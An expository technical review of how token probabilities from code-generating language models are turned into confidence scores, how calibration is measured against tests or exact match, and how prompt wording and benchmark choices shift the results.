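# Calibration of token-probability confidence in code-generating models, and how it changes when prompts are reworded

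## What token probabilities are and what it means for them to be calibrated

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes a written request, the prompt, and continues it with program text. The model computes a probability for each piece of text, or token, that it emits. Researchers have tried to build a confidence score from these probabilities, a number between 0 and 1 that a programmer could read as the chance that a finished program works. This reading is valid only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often programs with that score are correct. For example, about 80% of programs with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

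### What the probability is a probability of

Models write in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, an operator like `>=`, or a run of spaces. At each step the network takes the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Under greedy decoding (also called temperature zero) it picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same program each time. Under sampling it picks a token at random, favouring the more probable ones.

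The token probability is the figure for the token that the model actually emitted. For the i-th token t_i of a program written in answer to a prompt x, it is

p(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1}),

where everything to the right of the bar is what the model had to go on. The prompt is always there, for the first token and for the last.

The meaning of a token probability depends on how the model was trained. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex, an early code model, by further training a general language model on 159 GB of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Filters removed files that appeared to be automatically generated, had overlong lines or contained too few alphanumeric characters, but did not test whether the code worked. Training then adjusted the network to raise the probability of whichever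 token came next in those files. A token probability of 0.9 therefore means roughly that, in text like the training data, this token follows a context like this one nine times out of ten.

There is good reason to expect such figures to be accurate. The usual training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that in some class of contexts a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7, but that token comes next only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Had the model given 0.6 instead, the loss would have been about 0.673. Whenever the probability differs from the frequency, closing the gap would lower the loss in this way. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model's confidence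 is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on that confidence would lower its loss. To conclude that trained models are calibrated, we must also assume that training finds and makes all the easy adjustments. They consider this assumption plausible but support it only in part.

The argument covers models trained only on this loss. Most models that people use have also been post-trained to follow instructions, often with rewards for whole responses rather than single tokens. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions that did not involve coding. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13 percentage points, and putting the question in the usual chat format added almost 3 more. For one small model, Qwen3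 4B, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.24. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found a consistent result on code. In the OpenCoder model family, the mean token probability of failing programs was 0.87 before instruction tuning and 0.92 after it. A post-trained model's token probabilities therefore only approximately describe the next token in text like the training data.

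### Calibration and how to see it

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Take all the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on 70% of them, and the same holds for the 20% days and the 90% days, the forecaster is well calibrated. In symbols, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Read from left to right: among the cases where the confidence was p, the share of correct ones is p.

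Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single rainy day neither confirms nor refutes a 30% forecast of rain. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration therefore depends on which collection is used, and a score can be calibrated on trivia questions but not on mathematics. Calibration is also a weak requirement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the annual average probability of rain every day, and who is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

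A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. Outputs are grouped into buckets by confidence, say ten of equal width from 0 to 1, and the height of the bar over each bucket is the share of its outputs that are correct. With perfect calibration, the tops of the bars lie on the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and bars above it mean underconfidence. A bucket with only six programs can be far from the diagonal by chance, so a careful diagram also shows how many outputs each bucket holds. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, drew such a diagram for Codex, treating each token as an output and counting it as correct if it matched the token in the original code. The bars lie close to the diagonal, as expected from the argument based on the training loss.

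Correctness has to be defined differently for a whole program. Chen and colleagues defined it by tests, arguing that comparing the text with a reference solution fails because many different programs do the same job. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function signature, a short description in English and an average of 7.7 tests. A program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem. They measured a model's ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes. If n programs are generated for a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For k = 1 this equals c/n, the pass rate. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem. Many later studies, including *Compound Prompt Constraints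 in LLM Code Generation* (2026), generate only one by greedy decoding, so their pass@1 is the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

Passing tests is an imperfect measure of correctness. The same 2026 study used HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with about 764 more tests per problem, which was created because wrong programs were passing the original tests. Tests can also reject correct code. When Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in real Python projects, about 7% of the completions that were identical to the original line failed the project's tests, since some tests depended on the network or on the order of execution. Exact matching would still have been a worse measure, because about half of the completions that passed did not match the original. The choice of measure affects calibration as well as pass rates. Spiess and colleagues found that raw scores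 were, in the best cases, well calibrated against exact match, but poorly calibrated against tests.

### Why likely code can be wrong code

One completion from Spiess and colleagues shows the problem. They gave GPT-3.5 the first line of a method called `clear`, which takes an optional tag, and the model filled in a line that rebuilds a list of jobs, keeping those whose tag differs from the one given. The mean token probability was 91%. The line is short, idiomatic and just what one might expect under that heading, and it is known to be buggy. (Called without a tag, for instance, it would keep every job that has one, which is presumably not what a method named `clear` is for.)

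Such overconfidence was common across thousands of line completions. Those with a mean token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. The pass rate over all completions was between 29% and 33%, depending on the model, so high-scoring completions were more likely to pass, but much less likely than their scores suggested. Some correct code also had low confidence.

A model can be right about each token and still wrong about the result, mostly because token probability concerns what text usually comes next, while a test result depends on what the finished program does. A tiny difference in the text can completely change the program's behaviour. Rathnasuriya and Yang show two programs that the model CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes, while the other compares only neighbours and fails, yet their mean token probabilities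 are about the same. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) describes a program by GPT-4o that fails because of one token, a comparison operator. Almost everything in such a program is right, so most of its token probabilities are high. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one has 0.5, the mean is still 0.9455.

A model can also give correct code a low probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that calibrated token probabilities mean little for facts, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. The same is surely true of code. A loop and a list comprehension can do the same thing, so the model has to split its probability between them, and then again among possible variable names. A low probability may therefore reflect only an arbitrary choice among good options.

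Training data contains bugs. If a mistake is common in public repositories, an accurate estimate of the next token will favour the mistake. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, found that Codex reproduced known one-statement bugs word for word up to twice as often as the known correct versions. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, had seven models complete code at places where programmers had once introduced bugs. The models wrote the buggy and the correct line about equally often (149 and 151 times on average), and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical one. Both studies chose places where programmers had already made mistakes, so the rates will not apply to ordinary code.

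In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked which half of each bug-and-fix pair had been in the training data. Where only the bug had been there, the mean token probability was higher for the bug in 60 to 62% of pairs, but the lowest token probability in the line was higher for the fix in 77 to 79%. Token probabilities therefore do hold information about correctness, and how much of it survives depends on how one combines them.

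Whether token probabilities are well calibrated, even before they are combined, depends on what counts as a correct token. Gros and Devanbu had stronger models repair failing programs with as few changes as possible, and counted a token as correct if the repair left it unchanged. By that standard, the average gap between token probability and correctness was 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, much larger than in the diagram for Codex. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the definition of a correct token may not explain the whole difference, but it very likely explains a good part of it.

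Models are sometimes well calibrated on whole answers without being trained for it. Nakkiran and colleagues asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first. The researchers propose that this kind of calibration requires the distribution of final answers to be predictable from the question alone, before the model generates its first token. All but the shortest programs probably resemble step-by-step solutions more than immediate answers, but the experiments included no code, and they measured confidence by repeated sampling rather than from the token probabilities of one output.

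### What a calibrated score would be for

A confidence score is useful when tests are missing, incomplete or need a lot of resources, as is common for newly written code. Where good tests exist, developers can run them instead. Spiess and colleagues suggest that a development team accept high-scoring code after a light review, review the middle range carefully, and reject low-scoring code or change the prompt. Rathnasuriya and Yang reduce this to two options, accept or abstain.

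Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, and they can calculate it if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a review costs R and always finds the defect, and a missed defect costs D. Accepting a program with a calibrated score of p without review has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, which is less than R when p is above 1 − R/D. If a defect costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9. The line completions described above that scored over 0.9 had a pass rate of only 52%. Under this rule they would be accepted, even though the expected cost of accepting one is 4.8 times the cost of reviewing it. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, call this kind of error False Trust and measure it as the share of all outputs that score at least 0.8 and are wrong. They chose this range as the one where developers are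 most likely to skip the review.

A threshold like this is set once on a collection of prompts, then applied to whatever people type. One developer may ask for "the numbers that occur more than once in the list" and another for "all duplicates", but the task and the tests are the same. Every token probability is conditional on the prompt, so rewording the prompt can shift all of them at once, even for an identical program. It can also lead the model to write a different program, which may be better or worse. The scores stay calibrated if the pass rate changes to match them, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the second wording raises every score by 0.04 and leaves the programs unchanged. Code that scored 0.87 and failed 13% of the time now scores 0.91 and is accepted without review, though it still fails just as often.

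Published calibration figures give little protection against this, since a benchmark such as HumanEval states each problem in only one way. Spiess and colleagues say that other phrasings of their prompts might have led to different results. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise against reusing a threshold across models or workloads, because the score that separated good programs from bad in one setting often failed to do so in another. They tested different models and benchmarks but did not vary the wording of each task.

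## Turning token probabilities into one confidence score

A threshold applies to one number per program, but a model produces one probability per token, and even a short function may have fifty tokens. Researchers combine these probabilities in several ways, and the results for the same program can range from 0.18 to 0.98. In the formulas below, p_i is the token probability p(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1}), and n is the number of tokens in the program.

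### Scores that use every token

The sequence probability is the product of all the token probabilities:

p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

This is the probability that the model would write exactly this program, token for token, if it sampled from its own probabilities. The mean token probability is the arithmetic average:

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

The geometric mean corrects the product for length:

(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

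Some papers call the geometric mean the normalised sequence likelihood. Others report its reciprocal, the perplexity.

If a program has 50 tokens, 49 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.30, the product of the probabilities is 0.183, the arithmetic mean is 0.976 and the geometric mean is 0.967. The two means are close here, but if the 0.30 token had a probability of 0.001 instead, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.970, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.862. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the geometric mean as sensitive to small probabilities and the arithmetic mean as sensitive to large ones.

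The product depends heavily on length. A program of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a sequence probability of 0.134, which is lower than the 0.183 of the 50-token program, even though the longer program has no token with a probability below 0.99. A threshold on sequence probability is therefore partly a threshold on length. Some penalty for length may be fair, since a longer program has more places to go wrong. However, p_i is the probability of a particular piece of text, and a different piece might have been just as correct. The product would be the right score if p_i were instead the probability that token i is correct given that all earlier tokens are, and if a single wrong token always made the program incorrect.

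### Scores that use the least likely tokens

Both averages have the opposite weakness of diluting a single doubtful token. Lin and colleagues had 14 open models revise existing code by fixing bugs, patching security holes or acting on a reviewer's comment. For every model and task, most token probabilities were high and a few were far lower. The median skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was between −7.7 and −3.1. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a study of uncertainty in code generation, argues that these few tokens matter most, because a wrong token does far more damage in code than a wrong word does in ordinary prose.

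The simplest score of this kind is the minimum, the smallest p_i in the program, which is 0.30 in the 50-token example. A single doubtful token can determine this score, even if that token is harmless.

Rathnasuriya and Yang average the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens. In the example, that is five tokens, with an average of (0.30 + 4 × 0.99) / 5 = 0.852. The score still depends on program length. In a 200-token program, the same unlikely token would be one of 20 averaged, and the score would be about 0.96. In practice, programs have more than one unlikely token. For the programs that CodeLlama wrote for HumanEval+, the mean token probability was about 0.96 and the bottom-10% average was about 0.67.

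The lowest-K average uses a number of tokens, K, chosen separately for each program. Lin and colleagues sort the token probabilities from lowest to highest, use an algorithm to find where the rising curve flattens, and average the K probabilities up to and including that point. In the example, the curve flattens at the second token, so K would be 2 and the score 0.645.

Their attention-weighted score is meant to ignore tokens that are unlikely but unimportant. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Let w_i be 1 plus the total attention that later tokens give to token i. The method ranks tokens by w_i × (1 − p_i), takes the top K, and averages their probabilities. An unlikely token therefore ranks higher if much of the later code draws on it. The plain minimum still performed best of the five scores they compared.

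### Entropy

All the scores so far use only the probability of the token that the model emitted. Entropy also takes account of the alternatives. At position i it is

H_i = −Σ_v p(v | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1}) ln p(v | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1}),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the emitted token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If 500 alternatives have 0.001 each, it is 3.80. The token probability is the same in both cases, but the first model is choosing between two options and the second has hardly narrowed them down.

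Averaging entropy over a whole program also dilutes the positions where the model is uncertain, so *Code Is More Than Text* proposes top-K entropy, the average of the K largest values of H_i, with K = 5. Setting K to 1 would give the maximum entropy, which a single unimportant spike can dominate.

Entropy rises with doubt and can exceed 1, so it must be converted before it can serve as a confidence score. Rathnasuriya and Yang convert entropy H to e^(−H), which turns 0.69 into 0.50 and 3.80 into 0.02. The result lies between 0 and 1, but the conversion doesn't ensure that it matches the rate at which programs pass their tests. *Code Is More Than Text* avoids this problem by testing only whether its scores rank correct programs above incorrect ones.

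### Why a low score need not signal doubt

Splitting probability among equally correct programs can lower a score more than uncertainty about correctness does. In another hypothetical program of 50 tokens, the model has three equally good options at each of four positions, such as different variable names, and gives each option a probability of 1/3. The other 46 tokens each have a probability of 0.99. There are 3^4 = 81 equally good versions of this program. Their combined probability is about 0.63, but each version has a probability of only about 0.008.

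| Score | One token at 0.30, 49 at 0.99 | Four tokens at 1/3, 46 at 0.99 | 200 tokens at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.183 | 0.008 | 0.134 |
| Mean token probability | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.990 |
| Geometric mean | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.990 |
| Bottom-10% average | 0.852 | 0.465 | 0.990 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

If the token at 0.30 in the first program is a dubious comparison operator, that program is more likely to be wrong. Yet every score except the minimum is lower for the second program, where only the names are in doubt. Correcting for length doesn't help, because the lower scores come from the number of acceptable names.

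A developer wants to know something closer to the total probability of all correct programs, which is the chance that a program sampled from the model passes. The sequence probability is only one term in that sum, and for most tasks nobody can list the others. Spiess and colleagues found a large difference on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of them, but the average gap between sequence probability and pass rate was 0.71, so most of the sequence probabilities must have been close to zero.

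Scores based on the least likely tokens have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found that these scores ranked revisions less well than the averages did when the model was acting on a reviewer's comment, but not when it was fixing a problem found by an automatic checker. They suggest that a reviewer's comment allows more acceptable edits, so a low probability more often reflects a choice among them. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

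### Choices that change the number

Two researchers can use the same formula on the same program and get different scores if they count different tokens or read the tokens' probabilities differently.

Comments are the clearest case of tokens that change the score without changing what the program does. Suppose the model adds a comment of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, to the program with one token at 0.30. The mean drops from 0.976 to 0.869 and the bottom-10% average from 0.852 to 0.557. *Code Is More Than Text* calculated top-5 entropy separately for code and comments written by Qwen3-14B and evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC was 0.716 for code tokens alone, 0.375 for comments alone and 0.728 for all tokens together. The result for comments means that a correct program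 tended to have more uncertain comments than an incorrect one. The paper recommends keeping comments because including them raised AUROC, but a difference of 0.012 for one model is weak support.

Chat models often put an introductory sentence and a code-block marker before the program, which raises the same question of which tokens to count. Lin and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening code-block marker so that the reply would start with code. Another option is to extract the program from the reply and recompute its token probabilities, but the text may then split into different tokens, for example because a leading space is missing.

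When the sampling temperature is above zero, the model sometimes picks an unlikely token, so programs written for the same prompt can have different scores. Temperature also changes the probabilities. A temperature of T raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so two candidates at 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16 when T is 0.5. A study should therefore state whether its scores use the probabilities from before or after this adjustment. As T approaches zero, the adjusted probability of the top token approaches 1, so the score of a greedily decoded program is informative only if it uses the unadjusted probabilities.

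Output limits can cut a program off before it is finished. The truncated program will almost certainly fail its tests, but its tokens may all be likely, and its sequence probability is higher than the complete program's would have been. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of a whole program only if it includes the special token that ends the model's output. Without that token, it is the probability that the output begins with this text.

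The largest complication may be reasoning text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each program token is then conditional on that text as well as on the prompt:

p(t_i | x, r, t_1, …, t_{i−1}),

where r is the reasoning. If the reasoning already contains a draft of the function, the final version is mostly a copy, and its token probabilities will be close to 1 whether or not the draft was right. The model made the uncertain decisions earlier, in tokens that the score leaves out. Including them would not be a simple remedy, since reasoning can be worded in even more ways than code.

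### One answer scored under different prompts

The text before the answer can matter more than any of these choices. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured its effect on short factual answers rather than code. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model answered under a prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept the answer fixed and computed its token probabilities under other prompts, which is called rescoring.

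The geometric mean of the token probabilities averaged 0.149 when the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", and 0.732 under the prompt that had produced the answers. The answers and their correctness were the same in both cases. The average score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, so one could call the same models underconfident or overconfident depending on which prompt was used to compute the probabilities.

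The ranking of the answers by confidence changed too. The average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in every combination. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising or lowering all the scores by the same amount could not have caused this.

Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one piece at a time. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn made little difference. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the average score from 0.185 to 0.562. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an improbable way to begin. Similarly, whether a prompt asks for code only could affect the probabilities of a program's first tokens. In a long program, a few unlikely opening tokens would barely affect the mean but would lower the minimum.

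The formula for combining token probabilities mattered less than the prompt. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean shifted the comparison with the confidence the models stated in words about a fifth as much as changing the prompt did. But these answers were only a few tokens long, and the table shows that the choice of formula can matter a great deal for a program.

In all 20 combinations, a correction fitted under one prompt and applied to the other gave a worse Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, than a correction fitted under the prompt in use. Kim and Kang conclude that token probabilities should come from the prompt that produced the answer and that any threshold should be set under that same prompt. They also ask researchers to report the complete prompt with its chat formatting, the decoding method, the formula and the rule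 for judging correctness. In their targeted review of twelve earlier studies, they found that the studies did not fully state the prompt behind the score for four of the 15 methods of measuring confidence.

The study suggests that rewording a prompt could affect calibration, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much. Its prompts asked for different kinds of reply, whereas two wordings of a programming task may differ only in a phrase. When both prompts asked for the letter of a multiple-choice option, the effect on calibration was small for four of the five models. The study also did not cover answers preceded by reasoning.

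### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its token probabilities, which is one reason Rathnasuriya and Yang, and Lin and colleagues, studied only open models. Users of a closed model can see only the probabilities the provider returns.

Microsoft's reference for the OpenAI models it hosts lists a "logprobs" setting, off by default, that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability. OpenAI warns in its own reference that support for such settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. According to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no reasoning model since o1-preview has returned token probabilities. Users in two later threads, *GPT-5.1/5.2* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, report that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do return them with reasoning switched off. Even then,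 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list when the user required output in a fixed data format.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but users have reported that some newer models don't return them. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user later quoted an error message saying that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support them, although the same request had worked before. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

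Most of this information comes from individual users, who have tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Support for token probabilities has also changed between models, so a researcher has to test the exact model and settings before planning a study. Services that provide access usually return probabilities for only the emitted token and a limited number of alternatives (the forum users requested 1, 5 or 20), which allows only an approximate entropy. They do not return attention weights. Published measurements on code therefore come mainly from open models and older closed ones such as Codex and GPT-3.5.

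### Asking the model for its confidence

Two other scores are often used for comparison, and both come from asking the model about its answer. Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes on request, such as "0.85". Spiess and colleagues showed the model the task and its own program and asked for a number, with extra rules for replies without one. This method works with any model, open or closed, but the score can also depend on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence on one set of questions was 0.114 higher for a correct answer in its standard form than for an accepted alternative. Over all the questions, it was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

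Self-judged probability comes from a true-or-false question. The model sees its program, has to say whether it is correct, and the score is the probability that it gives to the token "True". Some of the probability may go to variants such as "true" in lower case, so Spiess and colleagues also calculated a normalised version,

P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

If "True" has a probability of 0.3 and "False" 0.1, the raw score is 0.3 and the normalised score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This method needs token probabilities at only one position, so it doesn't have to combine scores across tokens, and a longer program doesn't directly lower the score.

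Both comparators estimate whether the program is correct, rather than how likely its text is. That doesn't make them more accurate, and Spiess and colleagues found no consistent relationship between them and the scores computed from the program's own tokens. The comparators also depend on the wording of both the original task and the question about the program.

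## Measuring calibration and avoiding misleading results

To test whether a confidence score is calibrated, a researcher needs a label for every program (1 if it is correct, 0 if it isn't) and a measure that compares the scores with the labels. A poor choice of label or measure can make a useless score look good.

### Choosing the correctness label

Exact match is the easiest label to compute, but it counts working code as wrong when it differs from the original. Spiess and colleagues applied exact match and tests to 1,988 line completions from 50 open-source Python projects. Of GPT-3.5's completions, 33% passed the tests and 24% matched the original. About half of the completions that passed did not match, and some of those that matched (6.89%) failed because of flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code.

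These figures are not quite consistent. If 6.89% of the exact matches failed their tests, only about a third of the passing completions can have differed from the original, not half. If 6.89% is instead a share of all completions, "half" is right, but more than a quarter of the exact matches failed. Exact match and test results disagree on about 13% of all completions under the first reading and 23% under the second.

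Calibration results depend heavily on how correctness is labeled. Spiess and colleagues recalibrated the scores by Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed correctness, and then measured how much better the recalibrated scores predicted correctness than the overall pass rate did. For mean token probability and sequence probability across three models, this improvement, the skill score defined below, was 0.07 to 0.09 with labels from tests and 0.30 to 0.43 with labels from exact match.

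Sequence probability probably predicts exact match better than it predicts test results because it and exact match both concern one particular text. Even completion length had a skill score of 0.06 to 0.09 against exact match, but at most 0.01 against tests, presumably because short lines are easier to reproduce exactly. A good result against exact match is therefore weak evidence that a score can predict whether code works.

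Tests are the better label if there are enough of them. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built HumanEval+ in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by giving ChatGPT the reference solution for each HumanEval problem and asking for difficult inputs. They then made many more by changing those inputs slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. They discarded inputs the function was never meant to handle, ran each generated program and the reference solution on the rest, and compared the outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.1.

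HumanEval+ adds tests to HumanEval, and across 26 models these lowered pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. One incorrect program that had passed the original tests was meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but it converted the sorted result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The added tests also changed the ranking of models, with two models based on CodeLlama beating ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval.

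MBPP has the same weakness. It has 974 problems with three tests each, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a paper on training language models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a stronger version, MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests and omits some ill-formed problems. Researchers also drop problems themselves. Spiess and colleagues used 880 MBPP problems after excluding about 75 whose reference solutions failed the supplied tests. Rathnasuriya and Yang used 378 problems from MBPP+, and Gros and Devanbu started from 356. Two calibration figures for "MBPP" may therefore come from rather different sets of problems.

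A stronger test suite lowers the pass rate but doesn't change the confidence scores. If the average score is 0.95 and the pass rate drops from 80% to 65%, overconfidence doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. If the scores are too low on average, as sequence probabilities often are, the same drop would make calibration look better.

Errors in the labels also distort a reliability diagram in a predictable way. If the tests reject a share a of correct programs and accept a share b of incorrect ones, then a group of programs of which a share q is truly correct will have a pass rate of

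q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

Faulty tests can make perfectly calibrated scores look miscalibrated. If flaky tests reject 7% of correct programs, programs scored 0.9 would pass only 84% of the time, so the scores would look overconfident. If weak tests accept 20% of incorrect programs, programs scored 0.4 would pass 52% of the time, and the scores would look underconfident.

Adding tests doesn't fix a benchmark problem that is itself faulty. Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, and that some descriptions were too vague to determine what the function should do, for instance with invalid input. A model can follow a reasonable interpretation of a vague description and still fail the tests. Rewording a prompt can remove or add this kind of ambiguity while the tests stay the same.

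Functional tests also don't check whether code is safe to run. Siddiq and colleagues used 100 Python tasks chosen for their security risks, and counted a program as secure only if it passed all its functional tests and no exploit test succeeded. At temperature zero, 14.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs met this standard. The average gap between the model's token-probability score and this pass/fail label was 0.81, but any score that stays around 0.95 would produce a similar gap when so few programs are secure.

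They also compared the two kinds of correctness using verbalized confidence, and concluded that models judge security better than function. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap was 0.40 to 0.43 for security and 0.55 to 0.59 for function. But the model answered a different question for each kind, so the confidence score changed along with the label. The security question also told the model to assume that the program passed its functional tests, while the security label required the program to pass them. Elsewhere the paper reports the same security figure as 0.46 to 0.48. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, and the difference can't be attributed to the label alone.

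Whether a program is labeled correct also depends on the test machine's settings. Siddiq and colleagues gave each program ten seconds, 512 MB of memory and no network access, so a correct program that needed more than ten seconds counted as a failure.

### Four measures and a worked example

In the formulas below, c_i is the confidence score of program i, y_i is its label, N is the number of programs and r is the overall pass rate.

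Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and pass rate. It requires sorting the programs into buckets B_1, …, B_M by score:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |pass rate in B_m − mean score in B_m|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label, and needs no buckets:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better, but how low it can easily go depends on the pass rate. Someone who gave every program the score r would get a Brier score of r(1 − r). The skill score is the relative improvement over this:

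skill = (r(1 − r) − Brier) / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that does as well as always predicting the overall pass rate scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

AUROC compares every correct program with every incorrect one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct program scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

Take 100 programs, 70 of them correct. The table shows how four different scores for these programs would come out.

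| Score | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every program | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for every program | 0.25 | 0.2725 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for 60 programs (54 correct), 0.4 for the other 40 (16 correct) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 for the same 60 programs, 0.90 for the same 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.79 |

For the score with values 0.9 and 0.4, the pass rates are 54/60 = 0.9 and 16/40 = 0.4, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is

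(54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 16 × 0.6² + 24 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.15,

and the skill score is (0.21 − 0.15) / 0.21, or about 0.29. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. The correct one scores higher in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them and ties in 708, which gives an AUROC of 1,650 / 2,100, or about 0.79.

ECE is 0 for both this useful score and a constant 0.70, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Replacing the score's values with 0.99 and 0.90 leaves AUROC unchanged because the order of the programs is the same. That version, which resembles a typical mean token probability, ranks the programs quite well, but someone who took its values literally would accept every program.

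The Brier score responds to both problems. When all the programs in a group have the same score, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = r(1 − r) + M − S

M is the average squared gap between a group's score and its pass rate, so it measures miscalibration. S is the average squared gap between a group's pass rate and the overall pass rate, so it measures how well the score separates programs that are likely to pass from those that aren't. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, M is 0 and S is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. With scores of 0.99 and 0.90, S is still 0.06 but M is 0.105. The skill score is positive only when S is larger than M, so it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

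The Brier score is also preferable to ECE because it is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when each program's score equals its true chance of passing. If that chance is q, a score of c has an expected squared error of q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest when c = q. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because giving every program the same score can also reduce it to zero.

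Comparing Brier scores between benchmarks is misleading when the pass rates differ. In tests by Rathnasuriya and Yang, CodeLlama's mean token probability after Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.248 on MBPP+ and 0.061 on BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 Python tasks. The BigCodeBench score is better because of the low pass rate. CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of the tasks, so a constant confidence of 0.065 would also have had a Brier score of 0.061. The skill score was about 0.001 on both benchmarks.

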